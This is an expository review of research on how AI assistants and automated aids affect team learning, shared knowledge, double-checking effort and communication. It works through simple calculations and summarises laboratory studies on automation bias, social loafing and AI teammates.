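Learning adds to knowledge, forgetting reduces it, and each kind of knowledge affects how fast the others grow. *AI: Not Always a Team Player*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a simulation run with typical settings. The AI at first speeds up both individual and collective learning, and productivity climbs to 12.5 times its starting level, higher than the team could reach without AI. But as members specialize in their own jobs, they find it harder to talk to each other about the work. After five weeks, the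 team is apparently forgetting shared knowledge faster than it is learning it. Productivity starts to fall only after about six months, probably because individual gains hide the collective loss for a while. Three years later, it is only about three times the starting level.

In *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, Anderson describes two causes of the loss. AI lets people specialize so fast that they no longer understand each other's work or even know who knows what. It also takes over tasks that used to build and maintain shared knowledge.

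A much simpler calculation than theirs shows how these assumptions can produce a rise followed by a fall. Suppose a team's output is individual skill multiplied by shared knowledge. Each month the team gains 10 units of shared knowledge by working together and forgets 10% of what it has, so its shared knowledge holds steady at 100 units. Then an AI assistant immediately raises individual skill by 60% but halves the monthly gain to 5 units. Output immediately rises 60%. As shared knowledge falls toward 50 units, output drops to 23% above its old level after six months and 3% above it after a year, and eventually settles 20% below it.

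If the assistant leaves the monthly gain at 10 units, output is permanently 60% higher. If it frees enough time for discussion to raise the gain to 12 units, output ends up 92% higher. So the long-run result depends on whether the assistant reduces or adds to what people learn together, which is what the two accounts disagree about. A simulation in which AI reduces shared learning can show how serious the consequences might be, but not that the reduction happens.

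It may not always do so. With an assistant, Tom may take on a billing task that he would have left to Marta, and so become less specialized. A team that had lost half its productivity would also probably change something before three years were up, perhaps by holding more meetings or rotating duties. The McCombs School of Business article mentions both as possible remedies.

The figures of 12.5 and three depend on the chosen settings, and the article gives no range for other plausible settings. Three times the starting level is still a large gain. Teams without AI also learn by doing, so whether AI has harmed the team by then depends on how productive a team without it would be at the same date. The article makes that comparison only for the peak.

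The article reports results on productivity, not on errors caught. It also describes what is lost mainly as shared understanding of the project, which is closer to a shared mental model than to a directory.

Other simulations had more encouraging results. In *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues found that machine learning can reduce an organization's need for people to explore new ideas. If so, the organization can do without some of the learning that people stop doing. Sturm and colleagues also found that people's adjustments to the machine learning systems mostly helped, though under some conditions they helped less or did harm.

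### Three checkers and one assistant

A team can also get worse at catching errors even when its directory of who knows what is intact. If three people check the same invoices independently and each finds 70% of the errors, together they miss 2.7%.

Suppose the three now get an assistant that finds 90% of the errors, and they all adopt its verdict. Each of them now catches 90% instead of 70%, but the team misses 10% of the errors, nearly four times as many as before, because three people repeating the same verdict amount to one check.

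The result is quite different if only one of them uses the assistant and the other two work without seeing its verdict:

| Checkers who adopt the assistant's verdict | Errors the team misses |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% |
| One | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9% |
| Two | 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% |
| Three | 10% |

The team does best when one person uses the assistant, because it gains a better checker and keeps two independent ones. When two people use it, the team does slightly worse than with no assistant. This assumes the assistant's misses are independent of the people's. If it tends to miss errors in the same invoices as they do, the benefit is smaller.

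The harm comes from people dropping their own search. If all three people check as before and the assistant serves as a fourth checker, the team misses only 0.27% of the errors. If each person instead adopts the assistant's verdict on a random quarter of the invoices and checks the rest alone, the team misses about 2.1%, which is still better than the 2.7% it misses without the assistant. People may find it hard to stop at a quarter, however. Meske and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI advice made people more accurate but left them with less unique knowledge.

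Copying the assistant can be the better choice. An assistant that found more than 97.3% of the errors would outperform the three independent checkers even if everyone copied it, and they would have much less work to do. Three people with the same training are also unlikely to be fully independent, and the more their misses overlap, the less accurate an assistant has to be to outperform them.

Each person catches 90% of errors instead of 70% when they start copying the assistant, whatever the others do. A manager who scores the checkers one at a time will see three improvements and encourage all of them, but the second checker to start copying raises the share of errors the team misses from 0.9% to 3%, and the third raises it to 10%.

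## Laboratory studies of people checking automation together

People who share the job of checking for errors may not search as hard as they would alone. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested this by having people monitor an automated system, alone or in pairs, and measuring the errors they catch, the effort they put into checking, or both. These experiments did not measure whether each partner knew what the other knew.

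### What people miss when they have an aid

Automation bias, or relying on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself, can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. If the online shop used an AI reviewer, Ines would make this error if she overlooked Tom's early rounding because the reviewer did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Ines would make this error if she changed a correct tax rate on the reviewer's advice while the official rates were open on her screen.

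*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did tasks modeled on flying an airliner. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when to respond and how. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

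Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Because the aid was usually right, they still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds.

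### Two-person crews

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person would help. They had 48 students do the flying tasks alone and another 96 do them in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

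Sessions averaged 1.85 errors of omission and 3.25 errors of commission, and pairs did not differ significantly from people working alone. If one person misses 31% of the unannounced events, two people searching independently and equally hard should both miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would very probably have detected a gap that large, though a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

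The errors may have had causes other than low effort by the co-pilots. The co-pilots also had sums to do, and when they noticed a problem they had to tell the pilot, who then had to press the button. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a co-pilot could spot a problem and still be too late. The researchers counted errors but not how often each person looked at the instruments, so their results cannot separate low effort from slow communication.

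Students also received one of three kinds of training. Those who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it made 2.59 errors of commission, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could verify the aid's instructions. Students told that they must verify the instructions made 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen did not help either. Neither the training nor the on-screen prompt reduced errors of omission. This is plausible because an aid that misses a problem gives people no reason to look for it, whereas a wrong instruction gives them something to check.

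A 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell appears to be the companion experiment that Skitka describes, which tested pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center only in two-person crews. It can show that pairs of trained pilots make these errors too, but not whether pilots working alone would make more. Researchers still often cite it as further evidence that two people do no better than one.

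In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits accountable for their performance did not significantly change how well they performed. However, the pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

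### Measuring effort in a simulated chemical plant

Social loafing, the drop in effort when people share a task, affects even simple physical work. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled a rope less hard when others joined in. People loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when their work duplicates someone else's. Many double checks meet all three conditions. But people sometimes work harder in a group, such as when they compete or try to make up for a weak partner.

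For *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey of the Technical University of Berlin measured effort directly by recording which information people opened. They gave 36 people, nearly all students, three jobs to do at once in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant by working valves in the right order, and monitored an automated system that controlled a series of reaction chambers. The system might report that a chamber was too hot and that cooling was about to start. To check this fully, a participant had to open two readings. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared from the screen.

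Some participants did all three jobs alone. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same chambers and that only their joint result would count. The computers were not connected, and the researchers combined the two people's records afterwards.

Over 48 minutes and 144 chambers, people working alone fully checked 112.3 chambers on average, while people with a partner checked 84.6. Between them, the two members of a pair checked 125.0, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone.

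Two people who each checked as much as a solo participant, and chose their chambers independently, would have covered about 137 chambers between them. The pairs achieved about half of that expected gain over one person working alone, but the experiment was too small to distinguish this from no gain at all. More worryingly, pairs were clearly ahead only for about the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone began to check more, while people with partners checked slightly less.

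That experiment measured how much people checked the automation but not whether they caught failures, because the automation never failed. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already studied failures with 46 people and a similar simulated plant. People with a partner checked less than people working alone and were more likely to miss surprise failures. The loss was smaller among those who expected the researchers to track their individual checking and report it to them.

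Cymek followed this up with two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who had a partner and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so pairs did no better than individuals. When people with partners expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

This is good evidence that motivation caused much of the loss, because the promise of feedback didn't give anyone more time or skill. It also suggests that the shop could reduce the loss with little effort by recording who reviewed each change and later telling reviewers which errors they had missed. This would work only for errors that somebody eventually found.

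### One check after another

In the chemical plant, partners monitored the same chambers at the same time, an arrangement researchers call parallel redundancy. Neither could see what the other had checked, and anyone who skipped a chamber gained a few seconds for their other jobs. In sequential redundancy, one person finishes before the next begins. For example, if Ines reviews Tom's code and then Olek reviews it, Olek can take his time, and the team can decide whether to show him Ines's comments.

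Suppose Ines checks an automated system's output and Olek then checks it too. Unless his check is blinded, Olek would see Ines's findings, and this could affect how hard each of them works. Ines might work harder because Olek would see what she had missed. Olek might work less hard once he had learned that she missed very little.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports that earlier studies partly support this. In a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable colleague did not. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had people check the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Neither partner loafed when the checks were blinded. The second person checked much less when they could see the results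 of a highly reliable first person, but even then, pairs found more defects than people working alone.

For the 2024 experiments, Cymek removed the other tasks. Participants looked for a letter E hidden in grainy images that resembled mammograms. Some images also contained a misleading F. Participants moved a small window over each image to sharpen it, which let Cymek record how much they uncovered and for how long. The 320 images contained 36 targets. A colored frame signaled when participants had spent more than about nine seconds per image, but they could continue as long as they liked.

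In the blinded experiment (60 participants), nobody saw their partner's marks. In the nonblinded experiment (57 participants), the second inspectors saw marks they believed were their partner's. A script had actually made them. It found every target in the first 240 images and missed all nine in the last 80, as a good colleague might after becoming tired.

| Experiment | Who inspected | Seconds per image | Targets found out of 9 | False alarms in 320 images |
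|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | One person alone | 7.95 | 3.58 | 1.60 |
| Blinded | Both partners combined | 15.31 | 6.38 | 3.00 |
| Nonblinded | One person alone | 7.62 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Nonblinded | First inspector | 8.89 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Nonblinded | Second inspector | 7.02 | 3.05 | 0.42 |
| Nonblinded | Both partners combined | 16.04 | 6.06 | 4.28 |

The target figures in the blinded rows are averages over four sets of 80 images with nine targets each. The figures in the nonblinded rows come from the last set, in which the second inspectors had no marks to help them.

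In the blinded experiment, people with partners showed no sign of loafing. They searched about as long and uncovered about as much of each image as people working alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person. Two people who each found 40% independently would be expected to find about 64% between them, so the pairs did at least that well. They also raised nearly twice as many false alarms as people working alone.

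In the nonblinded experiment, second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors. But they did not spend significantly less time or find significantly fewer targets than people working alone, so it isn't clear that they were loafing. The gap may be partly due to first inspectors working harder because they knew someone would see their marks.

The second inspectors raised very few false alarms, perhaps because seeing their partner's marks made them more cautious about adding their own. That caution would be useful if false alarms took a lot of time or money to investigate, but it could also keep people from raising genuine doubts.

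Cymek concludes that neither method was clearly better for the pair as a whole, but the comparison is not quite fair to either method. The combined nonblinded score adds the targets found by real first inspectors to those found by people who had seen the script's marks, so no second inspector reviewed a real partner's work. The script also never marked a wrong spot, so the experiment doesn't show whether second inspectors would have removed a first inspector's false alarms, which could be a major advantage of letting them see the earlier marks.

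### Working after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, replaced the first inspector with a robot. They asked 42 students to look for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received images on which an industrial robot arm called Panda had supposedly marked the defects. The robot did not inspect anything, but students saw it move over some boards at the start and could hear it working behind a partition.

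The robot's marks were correct and complete for the first 240 images, but it missed five defects in the last 80. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of these on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Yet both groups uncovered similar areas of the boards, spent similar amounts of time on them, and reported putting in a lot of effort.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that students working after the robot kept moving the window over the boards but paid less attention to what it uncovered. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with an automated assistant, people opened the information that would have exposed an error, missed the error, and could not say what the information had been. If this is common, a company can't tell whether people are checking carefully just by recording how long they spend or which pages they open.

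The evidence for the gap is moderate. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about twice that. The researchers did not measure attention, so inattentive looking remains their best guess at an explanation for the gap.

Another possible explanation is that people tend to miss things they rarely find. Students working alone came across 24 defects in every 80 images. Those working after the robot, however, had seen 240 images without an unmarked defect. They may have tried just as hard but stopped expecting to find anything. But second inspectors in the 2024 experiment had also gone through 240 images without an unmarked target, and they did not do significantly worse than people working alone.

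The best remedy depends on the explanation. If people have lost motivation, individual feedback may help. If errors have become too rare, planting some may help more, as airports do when they insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans. The shop could occasionally slip a faulty billing change past its AI reviewer and see whether Ines catches it.

In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues extend the idea of loafing to people who follow an AI system's recommendations without thinking them through. They consider how this could happen, and the circuit-board experiment gives a first indication that something like it does happen.

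### Why pairs often still do better

A second checker can make less effort and still be worth having. Suppose that people find 25% fewer errors when they have a partner, as in the 2018 experiments, and that their misses are independent:

| Share one person finds alone | Share each person finds with a partner | Share the pair finds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 51% |
| 70% | 52.5% | 77% |
| 89% | 67% | 89% |
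| 95% | 71% | 92% |

Even a half-hearted partner will find some errors on a hard task, because one person misses so many. When one person already finds nearly everything, the loss of effort from working in a pair can outweigh the little that a partner adds. This may help explain why pairs clearly did better in the 2024 image search, where people working alone found only about 40% of the targets. The 2018 pairs could have lost their whole advantage to loafing if people working alone found around 89% of the failures, or a lower share if partners tended to miss the same ones.

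Adding people does not necessarily solve the problem. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by Sagan, who studies nuclear security, that assumes each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

The same reasoning applies to the robot. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, and if students kept all of its correct marks and found 3.3 of the other five, together they found about 98%. Students working alone found about 80%, so a manager choosing between the two arrangements would do better with the robot and the student. But the students working with the robot still missed about 1.7 defects, roughly twice the 0.8 they would have missed if they had searched as well after the robot as they did alone.

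### From students to colleagues

Most of these experiments had about 20 people or fewer in each group, so a result of "no significant difference" often doesn't rule out a useful gain or a serious loss. Most participants were students with little experience of the task, working for an hour or two at most. Professionals know what they are looking for and have more to lose if they miss it, which might keep them alert.

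Longer shifts could have the opposite effect. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Linda Onnasch, a co-author of the circuit-board study, expects motivation to fall much more when the work is routine and people get little feedback. People in a laboratory also know that someone is watching them. The experiments may therefore understate how much less effort people would make after months with a reliable system. Only field studies with skilled workers could show by how much.

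The automation was also much simpler than a current AI assistant. It announced an event, adjusted a chamber or marked a spot, and gave no reasons. Ines can ask an assistant why it flagged a tax rate as wrong and check its explanation against the official rule. That could help her notice a bad recommendation, but a fluent explanation could also persuade her to accept one.

Partners in the Berlin experiments could not discuss what they saw, whereas a ship's navigator who hears a doubtful bearing can ask about it immediately. One good question may help more than a second silent search. Colleagues also know each other's track records, and Conte and Jacobs's finding about reliable partners suggests that the engineers who trust Marta most on billing may check her work least.

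## Experiments with an AI member in the team

In the circuit-board study, the robot worked behind a partition, and the students who worked after it never had to coordinate with it. People do have to adjust to an AI teammate that writes in the same chat, moves through the same space or flies the aircraft they are directing. This may change how they deal with each other. Researchers have tested this with a video game character, a simulated drone pilot, a hospital ventilator and, more recently, language models.

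### How a better player can make a team worse

In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) asked teams to play a cooking game on the Nintendo Switch. Each team had one minute to collect the ingredients for a recipe, which takes some planning and a sense of where teammates are heading. In randomly chosen teams, the researchers replaced one human with the game's own automated player, which outperforms the vast majority of people.

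Those teams did worse anyway. Columbia Business School, where Kogut teaches, reports that people became worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into their teammates more often. They also put in less effort and trusted their team less. Many disliked playing with the automated player even when it earned them a larger bonus, and they became more suspicious of it afterwards.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Four people each collect ten ingredients, for a total of 40. An automated player that collects 14 replaces one of them, which should raise the total to 44. But if the players get in each other's way and the three remaining people each collect two fewer, the total drops to 38. The more people whose work depends on that of the automated player, the better it has to be to keep the team's total from falling.

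The loss was largest at first and among teams of low and medium skill. Highly skilled teams had no loss, perhaps because their routines made it easier to adapt to a new player. Any newcomer can disturb a team, as in the turnover experiment, so it is useful that the researchers also randomized the arrival of new human players, according to an earlier summary of *Super Mario Meets AI*.

The automated player could not tell anyone where it was going, but a language model can announce its plans. In the online shop, Tom and an AI teammate might both start rewriting the discount code on the same afternoon. If the AI posts its plan in the shared channel first, Tom can leave that file alone. Kogut suggests that written protocols would help firms integrate automated workers. But collisions in a game are obvious to everyone, while a wrongly rounded invoice looks much like any other, so a team could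 stop colliding and still miss errors of that kind.

### Fewer people to talk to

Before conversational language models existed, Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and colleagues put a synthetic pilot into three-member crews that flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. In an experiment published in 2018, ten crews had the synthetic pilot, ten had a novice human pilot, and ten had an experienced pilot played by one of the experimenters. Crews with the synthetic pilot did about as well on their missions as crews with a novice but processed targets less efficiently. Crews with the experienced pilot generally did best.

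In a related 2017 analysis, Demir, McNeese and Cooke found that crews with the synthetic pilot exchanged less information than all-human crews, both unprompted and on request. A good pilot gives the photographer the information she needs before she has to ask. The synthetic pilot was poor at this, but novices were not good at it either. The comparison with the experienced pilot therefore reflects communication skill as well as the difference between a person and a machine.

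How people talked about the pilot seems to have mattered less. In a later experiment, 44 people worked in pairs with a synthetic pilot. Those who spoke of it more as an object tended to find it less trustworthy, but whether people spoke of it as a person or an object was unrelated to how well the crews performed.

Other researchers have also found that people talk less when a teammate is an AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), members of human-only teams talked longer and more often than members of mixed teams, whatever their role, including when the task became harder. Rules that let members communicate more freely increased talk in both kinds of team. The researchers suggest that talking less may have contributed to the mixed teams' lower performance, though people may also talk less because a task is going badly.

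Part of the drop could come from having fewer pairs of people who can talk to each other. A team of three people has three such pairs, but only one remains when an AI takes one of the three places. Replacing one of the shop's four engineers with an AI would reduce the number of human pairs from six to three, however good the AI was, while adding the AI to the four would keep all six.

In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, published in July 2026, Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team chatted by text for 18 minutes about a moral dilemma set during a mountain rescue. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, playing a peer called Clever Lamarr.

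The consultant Scott Graffius examined the experiment in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026). By his account, the AI wrote more than anybody else, but its messages contained the least new information. Students who worked with it responded to each other less than students in all-human teams did, and reported less belonging and lower status. These differences appeared almost immediately. Students felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

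Graffius accepts these findings for the conditions tested, but points out that the all-human teams had one more person. Nixon and her colleagues used per-student measures to reduce this problem, but those don't account for the replies a third person might have made to remarks that the second ignored. They also didn't vary how much the AI wrote, so they can't show that its dominance made students feel less valued. A cleaner experiment would compare three people with the same three people plus an AI. That would be more informative for companies that add an assistant without removing anyone, though the existing experiment might be more informative for companies that plan to use an assistant instead of filling a vacancy.

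If colleagues respond to each other less, a team could become worse at knowing who knows what, since people learn this partly from each other's answers. *Coordinating Minds*, a conference poster from April 2026, hints at this. It describes an experiment that randomly assigned undergraduates to teams with or without an AI, in which students in the human-only teams reported significantly more mutual learning. But this was their own impression, and a student can feel that everyone learned a lot without being able to say who knew what.

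Less talk doesn't necessarily mean worse work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. Graffius notes that the mountain-rescue experiment had no strong measure of decision quality, so the students in it may have made decisions as good as anyone's.

### Encouragement and contradiction

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, ran a much larger experiment, with 905 people in online groups of three. Each group ranked equipment for surviving a crash in a freezing wilderness, debated what a self-driving car should do in an emergency, or thought up a film plot. Some groups were all human. Others included one or two AI members, instructed to be either supportive, by encouraging and agreeing often, or contrarian, by raising questions and counterarguments.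 The researchers didn't tell participants that AI might be present. Participants did the task alone, discussed it with their group for ten minutes, and then did it alone again.

Participants could barely tell the AI members from the humans. They labeled 31% of the AI members as AI, but also 28% of the humans.

In groups of two people and one AI, a contrarian AI still lowered psychological safety (the feeling that it is safe to take risks and admit mistakes in a team) by about 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups. Raters who did not know which groups contained an AI scored the quality of these discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower. A supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 standard deviations but did not reliably change psychological safety. The raters presumably scored whole transcripts, including what the AI wrote, so some of that improvement may come from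 the AI's own messages rather than from better discussion between the people.

In the survival task, however, people who had worked with one contrarian AI and one other person improved their own rankings about 0.85 standard deviations more than people from all-human groups did. They improved more even though they felt less safe and raters judged their discussion to be worse. This was the only one of the three tasks with an expert solution, and so the only one where corrected mistakes could be measured.

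The contradictions may have made people reconsider their answers. But the AI may also have given the right answer from its training data, which could have included the expert ranking because the exercise has been around since at least 1987. People who discussed the task with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human groups, although nobody had been instructed to challenge them, which supports the second explanation. However, a single supportive AI brought no reliable improvement. An experiment using an unfamiliar problem with no published solution would better distinguish the two explanations.

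Ten minutes among strangers is also too short to show how low psychological safety might harm a team. Yan and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire by Amy Edmondson, whose hospital study suggested that staff who fear blame keep quiet about errors. A contrarian AI in the shop might save Tom from a billing mistake this week but, after months of objecting to everything he posts, leave him less willing to mention his own doubts. This is speculation, and he might equally learn to take the objections less personally because, unlike the participants, he would know they came from a machine.

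### Picking up an assistant's words and focus

An AI can also influence conversations it takes no part in. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, asked 97 people to answer five customer complaints with help from ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed it to be warm and empathetic with some people and formal with others. Each participant then spent about five minutes talking face to face with an interviewer about how a customer service team should handle complaints.

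People who have just answered the same complaints will use many of the same words whatever the AI wrote. So the researchers counted how many words each remark shared with what the participant's own version of ChatGPT had written, and how many it shared with what somebody in the other group had seen. The averages were 3.00 and 2.79 words, so the AI's style added about one shared word for every five remarks. The effect is small, but the random assignment makes it fairly clear that the AI caused it.

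The second experiment involved 20 teams of three or four people, who spent 40 minutes on a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. At fixed intervals, they heard recorded messages from an assistant that the researchers had introduced as an AI. Its messages were either helpful or unhelpful, and its voice sounded either human or robotic. After the assistant used a term for something in the puzzle, the share of mentions in which the team used that term rose by about 6 percentage points. With a helpful assistant that sounded human, the share rose by 15 points. Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, although 77% of participants did not consider it part of their team.

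That shift in attention affects how many errors the team catches. Suppose Ines and Olek each have time to read only half of a long code change, and each finds 70% of the errors in the half they read. If they read different halves, they find 70% of all the errors. If an assistant's remark about tax rules leads both of them to read the tax half, they find 91% of the errors there and none elsewhere, which is about 46% of the total if the errors are evenly spread. But if the tax half contains more than about 77% of the errors, the remark helps, because they find more by both reading that half than by splitting the work.

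A helpful hint from the AI can therefore improve a review, and a misleading one can damage it even if nobody accepts a wrong answer. Asking Ines and Olek to decide what they will read before they see the assistant's comments would protect the review from misleading hints, but it would also lose some of the benefit of helpful ones.

Riedl and colleagues also asked people how far their team had agreed on a strategy, as a measure of shared mental models. When the assistant was helpful, agreement was similar whether it sounded human or robotic. When it was unhelpful, teams agreed less if it sounded human and more if it sounded robotic. The researchers think the robotic voice made it easier for people to treat the assistant as an outsider and unite against it. Each condition had only five teams, so the experiment needs repeating. Because every team had an assistant, the results can't show whether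 teams would have agreed more without one.

### Doubts at the bedside

The evidence that an AI can help people question each other comes from *Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023). The researchers observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses in 45 teams of four, each treating a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition. The AI was a ventilator that automatically adjusted the patient's breathing support, a job doctors and nurses used to do. It could not talk, so people had to search its screens to find out what it had recorded.

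The researchers coded 9,850 actions from video. They recorded when people sought information from a colleague or from the ventilator, when they proposed a new hypothesis about the diagnosis, and when they spoke up, meaning they voiced a doubt or contradicted what someone was saying or doing. In one example, a team member rejected a suggested diagnosis because the ventilator showed breathing volumes far too low for it. Sasou and Reason call this step indicating an error.

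The scores in the table compare how often one action directly followed another with how often this would happen by chance. Scores above 1.96 or below −1.96 count as statistically significant.

| First action | Next action | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking information from the ventilator | New hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Seeking information from the ventilator | Speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
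| Seeking information from a colleague | New hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Seeking information from a colleague | Speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the better teams, people were clearly more likely than chance to voice a doubt right after consulting the ventilator. The weaker teams consulted it about as often but didn't show this pattern. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to speak up when a machine's information supports them, because they risk less embarrassment or conflict. They also warn that people might come to hide behind the technology and stop voicing doubts that rest only on their own judgment.

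The evidence that better teams get more doubts out of the AI is stronger than the evidence that they get more ideas out of it. The difference between two independent scores of this kind varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4. By that rough test, the gap between the better and the weaker teams is three standard deviations for speaking up, which is hard to attribute to chance, but only about one for new hypotheses.

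The analysis covers only the very next action, so it doesn't show that asking colleagues suppresses doubt. Someone who asks a colleague usually has to wait for the answer, and perhaps ask another question, before objecting, whereas a reading on a screen is available at once. Better teams may also have members who understand ventilator readings well enough to see when a diagnosis doesn't fit them. If so, their knowledge would explain both the doubts and the good performance, and giving weaker teams more time with the machine would change little.

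Even so, the setting is more like a ship's bridge than a private chat window. The team worked around one patient, and the others could check any doubt that was based on a reading.

Todd Hall, a business researcher, likewise argues that working with AI can motivate people to interact more with one another, according to the University of Kansas article *Human-AI interactions stimulate coordination among co-workers and improve team performance, study finds*. Together with the findings on intensive-care teams, this suggests that the decline in talk among students and game players is not inevitable.

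### What practice and better models could change

Few of these experiments looked at errors, and fewer still at what members knew about each other:

| Study | Who knows what | Communication | Performance | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | No | No, but collisions | Yes | No |
| Synthetic drone pilot (2018) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* | No | Yes | No strong measure | No |
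| Yan and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through improved rankings |
| Riedl and colleagues | No, but shared mental models | Yes | No | No |
| Bienefeld and colleagues | Partly, through where people sought information | Yes | Yes | Partly, through doubts voiced |

Bienefeld and colleagues come closest to studying both what team members know about each other and how well they catch errors, but they did not record whether each doubt was justified or whether the team acted on it. They also did not test whether members had an accurate idea of each other's expertise. Hidden-profile tasks, which give each member facts that the others lack, come closer to testing this.

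Practice probably reduces some of the harm. The losses in the cooking game were largest early on, and most of the other teams consisted of strangers who worked with an AI for less than an hour. The intensive-care staff, by contrast, had used their ventilator for almost three years on average. This experience might partly explain why their results look better, as might their training and the fact that the ventilator did not take up speaking time.

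*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams that worked with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy in short weekly sessions over five weeks. The group's earlier experiments, including *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4, had each covered a single session. In some teams, Alex Ivy challenged the group when it agreed too quickly. In the others, it drew in quiet members and acknowledged overlooked remarks, but was not allowed to propose solutions. The software limited it to about 30% of the chat turns so that it couldn't flood the conversation as Clever Lamarr did.

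Students rated the supportive version as less helpful than the challenging one in every session, and some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". In the first week, students with the supportive version also gave their teams lower ratings for combining ideas and dealing with disagreement than students with the challenging version did, but by the end their ratings were higher.

It isn't clear that the supportive AI caused the improvement. Nixon and colleagues point out that the students may have bonded over an irritating AI teammate, and the teams that found the AI least helpful did improve the most. All 17 teams had an AI, so we can't tell how much an all-human team would have improved in five weeks. The ratings also come from just three questions about how the collaboration felt.

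The students revised their opinion of the AI from week to week, as members must to keep a directory up to date. Their trust in AI before the course did not predict how helpful they found it. But their ratings rose in sessions when it wrote more, and an AI that writes more is not necessarily right more often. If Tom judges the shop's AI reviewer by the length of its comments, he will form an opinion quickly, but it may not reflect how often the reviewer is right.

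Better models should help with some of the other problems. Clever Lamarr ran on a small model that could write only very short messages, and an AI with more to contribute might repeat itself less and give the students something to discuss. A better model could also make the loss of conversation worse, because people have less reason to wait for a colleague's answer when the AI gives a good one. The AI's influence over what a team pays attention to seems more likely to grow than to fade. In the treasure puzzle, people adopted the assistant's terms most readily when it was helpful and sounded human, and developers are trying to make AI systems do both.

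## Experiments on pooling knowledge with AI advice

People who hear the same assistant tend to pick up its words and focus on what it points out. They may also start giving the same answers, in which case nobody contradicts a wrong one. Several experiments have tested whether members of groups that use AI still know different things and pool what they know. The researchers scored answers, decisions and product ideas, but did not test whether members knew who knew what.

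### What people know that the AI does not

*Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "unique human knowledge" for what people know that an AI does not. A simple way to measure it is to count the cases that a person gets right and the AI gets wrong.

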